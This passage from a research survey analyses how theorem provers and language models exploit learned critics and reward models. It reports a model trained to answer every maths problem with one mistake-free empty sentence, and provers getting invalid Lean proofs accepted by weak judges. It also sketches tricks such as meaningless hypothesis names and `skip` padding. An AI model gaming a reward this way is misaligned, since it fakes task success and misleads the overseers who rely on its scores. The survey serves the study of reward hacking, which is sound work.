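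Time limits can also create a loophole. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, tactics in a failed proof score −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from there on. But if Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check the proof, every tactic scores 0. A prover could therefore get a slightly higher reward for a proof that times out than for one in which Lean finds an error.

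## What happens when a search or a policy maximises such a score?

Search and training both favour high-scoring states, so both tend to find the states that a critic overrates. A search does limited damage because it only chooses among tactics the prover already suggests. Training changes the prover, which can then produce more and more of whatever the critic overrates. Researchers have seen this with reward models for informal mathematics, and probably with a learned judge of finished Lean proofs, but apparently not yet with a learned progress critic.

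### Following the critic alone

George and colleagues varied the weight that a search gives to LeanProgress. The search always continued from the state s with the highest combined score,

C(s) = αN(s) + (1 − α)P(s).

Here P(s) is the prover's log-probability for the tactics that led to s. The critic's term is N(s) = −2n̂ / N_max, where n̂ is the predicted number of remaining steps and N_max is the largest possible number. The weight α runs from 0 (no critic) to 1 (critic only).

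| Weight on the critic | Mathlib theorems proved | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 45.2% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 18.5% | 1.1 |

Chance could explain the difference between 0.2 and 0.5 but not the collapse at 1. The collapse would make sense if the critic relies too much on how states look. If it scores short states higher, a search that follows it alone will pursue false goals like the one that unlabelled `generalize` produces, even when the prover gives that tactic a low probability. Liang and colleagues saw critic-guided searches repeat similar tactics and run into unprovable states.

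Ordinary prediction error unrelated to appearance would also explain the collapse. Suppose a search compares 32 states that are all five steps from the end, and the critic's errors are random with a standard deviation of two steps. The lowest of the 32 predictions will be about 0.9 steps on average. The search picks the state whose distance the critic underestimates most, so its choice is almost no guide to which state is best. Dead ends make this worse because LeanProgress gives them a finite number of steps too.

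A third explanation is that, with α = 1, the search no longer used the prover's log-probability. That score contains information about which tactics make sense, and it falls with every added tactic, which discourages the search from following one branch too far. George and colleagues didn't run a search that ignored both scores, so it isn't clear how much better than random the critic was.

Two of their other results suggest a small weight is fairly safe. With α = 0.2, sampling 8, 32 and 128 candidate tactics gave success rates of 42.9%, 45.2% and 47.2%. A larger pool contains more states for the critic to overrate, yet the search kept improving. However, only the runs with 32 samples were compared with runs without the critic, so the critic's contribution may have shrunk as the pool grew. Replacing the critic's underlying model with a more accurate one raised the success rate from 45.2%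 to 46.4%, which is consistent with ordinary error being part of the problem.

### When a fresh attempt always looks better

An overly optimistic estimate can also keep a search making fresh attempts without settling on any of them. One version of LEVER looks for proofs that cite few results from outside the theorem's subject. For each goal, it estimates how many outside results a fresh attempt would cite and compares this with the best decomposition so far. It makes the attempt if the estimate is sufficiently better.

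Jain and colleagues first set this estimate to 0 for every open goal, since a proof may not need any outside results. Fresh attempts always scored better than existing ones, so the search kept starting again until its graph of goals and attempts grew huge. They fixed this by raising the estimate to 4, the 25th percentile among their calibration goals. After that change, proofs from the run that weighted this objective most cited 42% fewer outside results on average than a baseline agent's.

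The search corrects its estimates by averaging the initial value with the results of real attempts. Suppose the initial value counts as much as one attempt, and the first attempt cites six outside results. If the initial value was 0, the new estimate is 3, so another attempt is still predicted to cite half as many results as the first. If it was 4, the new estimate is 5, which may be too small an improvement to justify trying again.

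This estimate was a hand-set constant and didn't measure progress. But a learned critic could cause the same trouble if it overrated states that the search had not yet explored. Whenever exploring one of these states showed how hard it was, another unexplored state would look more promising.

When LEVER searches for short proofs, it also makes its estimates deliberately optimistic, multiplying the predicted length of each open goal by 0.2 to encourage exploration. That may be one reason why searching for short proofs from the start took more compute than shortening finished ones.

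### Training on scores for written mathematics

The clearest evidence about training comes from reward models for informal mathematics. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution written in ordinary language. The Skywork models estimate the probability that a solution will succeed, much as some progress critics do, and their reward is the last step's score. The other model studied, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to find the first mistake, so its reward is the lowest score of any step.

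They began with a static test, in which a language model edited existing solutions and the reward models scored both versions on a scale from 0 to 1. These were the average changes for Qwen and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add redundant wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove redundant wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
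| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either Qwen or Skywork. Both detected altered numbers, but Skywork often failed to detect an unfounded assumption. On this evidence, both models, especially Qwen, seem reasonably robust to stylistic tricks.

A second test searched directly for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 tokens raised the average score that a smaller Skywork model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave to eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The added text was mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model's average score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell.

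Tiwari and colleagues then used the scores as the only reward for training a small language model on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistakes, so a reward model that detects mistakes does not penalise it.

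Qwen passed the rephrasing test and resisted the direct attack, but training against it failed completely. Neither test had included an answer without mathematics. A static test covers only the edits its designers thought of, but the model being trained can produce answers they didn't anticipate. The comparison is weaker for Skywork because the static test used the larger model and the training run used the smaller one.

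The trained model had little chance of earning reward through correct solutions, because it was small, the problems were hard, and its accuracy was near zero from the start. The experiment was therefore close to the case in the previous section's calculation, where a prover that never finishes a proof learns only from differences in the critic's score. A stronger model on easier problems might have found correct solutions often enough to limit the damage.

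To find out what the training against Skywork had taught, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems and scored them again:

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing the model's outputs removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The researchers attribute this part to style, because rephrasing should leave the mathematics unchanged. So training can make the scores of a model's outputs depend heavily on wording, even if rewording ordinary solutions hardly affects their scores.

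The 43% figure is approximate because rephrasing might also have lowered the scores of the untrained model's solutions, and Tiwari and colleagues do not report that comparison. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning. Almost none of the answers were correct, so other features that the reward model overrates must account for much of the 57%.

### What carries over to tactic states

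Lean rules out some of these tricks. A prover can't fill a proof with false algebra, because Lean rejects the steps, and it can't pass off an opening remark as a finished proof. Most provers also earn a reward for proofs that Lean accepts, while the model in this experiment had no equivalent reward. The researchers would soon notice if the critic's scores rose while the number of finished proofs stayed flat.

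Legal tactics still leave a lot of room, as `clear` and unlabelled `generalize` show. Lean even allows a kind of free text, because the prover can choose hypothesis names. The tactic

```
have therefore_done : True := trivial
```

adds the line `therefore_done : True` to the state and does nothing for the proof. A critic that reads names might respond to this as the small Skywork model responded to "Therefore", but no one seems to have tested it. Qwen's empty sentence also has a counterpart in Lean's `skip` tactic, which changes nothing. Repeating it would pay under the raw-score rule but not under the difference rule.

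The rephrasing test would work better in Lean than in ordinary language, because Lean can confirm that a rewrite preserves the mathematics. Researchers could take the states a trained prover reaches, rename the variables and hypotheses, and compare the critic's scores. Doing the same with states from the untrained prover would supply the missing comparison. Suppose training raises the average score from 0.25 to 0.65, and renaming lowers it to 0.45. If renaming lowers the untrained prover's average by only 0.05, 0.15 of the 0.40 gain, or about 38%, depends on names the prover learned to use.

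This test would miss tricks that lose information. With the length-based critic from the previous section, deleting `h` from the running example raises the score from 0.45 to 0.58, although the goal becomes false. Then replacing the remaining names with others of the same length leaves the score at 0.58, so the test would count the whole gain as substance. A gain that remains after renaming still has to be compared with the prover's success rate.

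### A Lean prover trained on a learned judge

Some reinforcement learning systems use progress critics, usually to guide a search. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* describes a system, inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero, that learns from its own searches. This raised its success rate on a set of theorems in the Metamath proof language from 65.4% to 82.6%, after training on the unproved theorems themselves. In such a system, a critic can affect which proofs the search finds, but a proof counts only if the proof checker accepts it. George and colleagues suggest using LeanProgress as a reward in future work.

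The closest published case uses a learned judge of whole proofs. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. They used the predictions to help train an 8-billion-parameter prover, aiming to reduce the time spent waiting for Lean. At each training step, the prover made eight attempts at each of 128 problems, and Lean and the judge checked the attempts at the same time. When the judge finished, every attempt that Lean had already checked received Lean's verdict, and most of the others received the judge's prediction.

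The study compared three judges. The strongest combined a classifier with a model that predicts Lean's messages, and accepted a proof only if both accepted it. The second was a similar classifier alone, and the third was ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier. Before training, the prover solved 53.8% of the miniF2F problems with one attempt per problem.

| Judge | Accuracy on a fixed benchmark | Invalid proofs accepted, step 25 → step 250 | miniF2F after training |
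|---|---|---|---|
| Two models combined | 87.8% | 17.8% → 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Classifier alone | 83.1% | 37.0% → 74.1% | 57.6% |
| ModernBERT | 58.6% | 87.6% → 99.6% | 48.4% |

Training on Lean's verdicts alone gave 62.4%, so the best judge did almost no harm. The weakest judge left the prover worse than before training. The miniF2F results come from about step 170, after one pass through the training problems, and the acceptance rates come from continuing the same runs.

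The judges didn't change during training, so their error rates rose because the prover was writing different proofs. Milikic and colleagues consider this consistent with the prover exploiting the judges' errors. The prover's proofs also seem to have become worse. If ModernBERT accepted nearly all the valid proofs as well as the invalid ones, its accuracy implies that the share of valid proofs fell from about half at step 25 to under 30% at step 125. Milikic and colleagues report how many invalid proofs each judge accepted, but not what those proofs had in common, so their results aren't evidence that surface features caused the judges' errors.

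Static benchmark accuracy gave some warning in this experiment, as the most accurate judge produced the best prover and the least accurate produced the worst. But the classifier alone was only 4.7 points less accurate than the best judge, and by step 250 it accepted nearly three quarters of invalid proofs. Ranking accuracy, another static measure, would have been misleading about ModernBERT. The model scored a valid benchmark proof above an invalid one 86% of the time, but the acceptance cut-off was so lenient that nearly everything passed.

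Lean's verdicts probably limited the damage. With the best judge, Lean supplied about 43% of the verdicts and the prover reached 62.2%. When that judge assessed every attempt without Lean, the prover reached 59.0%. With ModernBERT as the judge, Lean checked only about a third of the attempts before the judge finished, too few to prevent the decline.

A progress critic would be harder to correct in this way, because Lean can't check how many steps an unfinished proof still needs. Lean can check whether a finished proof is valid, and that result can replace a bad prediction even if it comes late.

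### Step rewards without a learned critic

Several provers have learned from simpler progress signals computed by fixed rules. *TacticZero* (2021) gives its prover a reward of 0.1 for creating new subgoals and 0.2 for solving one. A finished proof adds 5 or 15, depending on how often earlier attempts succeeded, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The penalty is meant to discourage progress that doesn't help with the main goal. It makes failure less attractive, but a prover that will fail anyway can still increase its total reward by solving more irrelevant subgoals.

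*Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) describes LeanListener, a prover whose training rewards depend on whether Lean accepts a tactic and how the tactic changes the number of open goals. LeanListener proved more theorems than the systems in its comparison. It failed on only one of the theorems that ReProver had proved in one step, but failed more often on those that had taken ReProver several steps. The paper suggests looking more than one step ahead during training. Longer proofs are harder in any case, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the goal count misled the prover. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, a goal-count bonus for finished proofs brought no clear benefit.

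*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* avoids estimating progress altogether. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1, while tactics in a failed proof get a small penalty that doubles from the first error onwards. The method then subtracts the success rate of the group of attempts, so a success on a hard theorem counts for more. It adds the result to the usual reward for the whole proof. With 64 attempts per problem, one of the two provers in the experiment, STP-Lean, achieved these success rates:

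| Reward used in training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original prover) | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Individual tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Across two provers, two benchmarks and two attempt budgets, the combined reward beat the whole-proof reward in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. The gains were small, about three problems on miniF2F. Rewarding only individual tactics did no better than leaving the prover unchanged, although the tactic scores already depended partly on whether the proof succeeded.

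This reward could encourage padding, since every extra tactic in a successful proof earns a good score. The average length of the prover's output stayed stable during training, so this doesn't seem to have happened. Changing how the tactic state is printed wouldn't help the prover, because the reward depends on Lean's verdict and the position of the first error.

The paper does not compare this reward with a learned one, on the grounds that no large set of Lean proofs with labels for each step existed. It gives an example of what Lean's verdict misses. In a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prover had to find every function f on the integers that satisfies a certain equation. It substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, recorded the results as nine new hypotheses and simplified them. It then called `omega`, a routine for linear integer arithmetic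 that can't handle an unknown function, and the proof failed. The harsher score applied only from the failed call onwards. The nine hypotheses were valid, so they received the milder score, as useful ones would have. Distinguishing them from useful ones requires an estimate of progress, but a critic that associates a growing list of hypotheses with progress would rate them highly.
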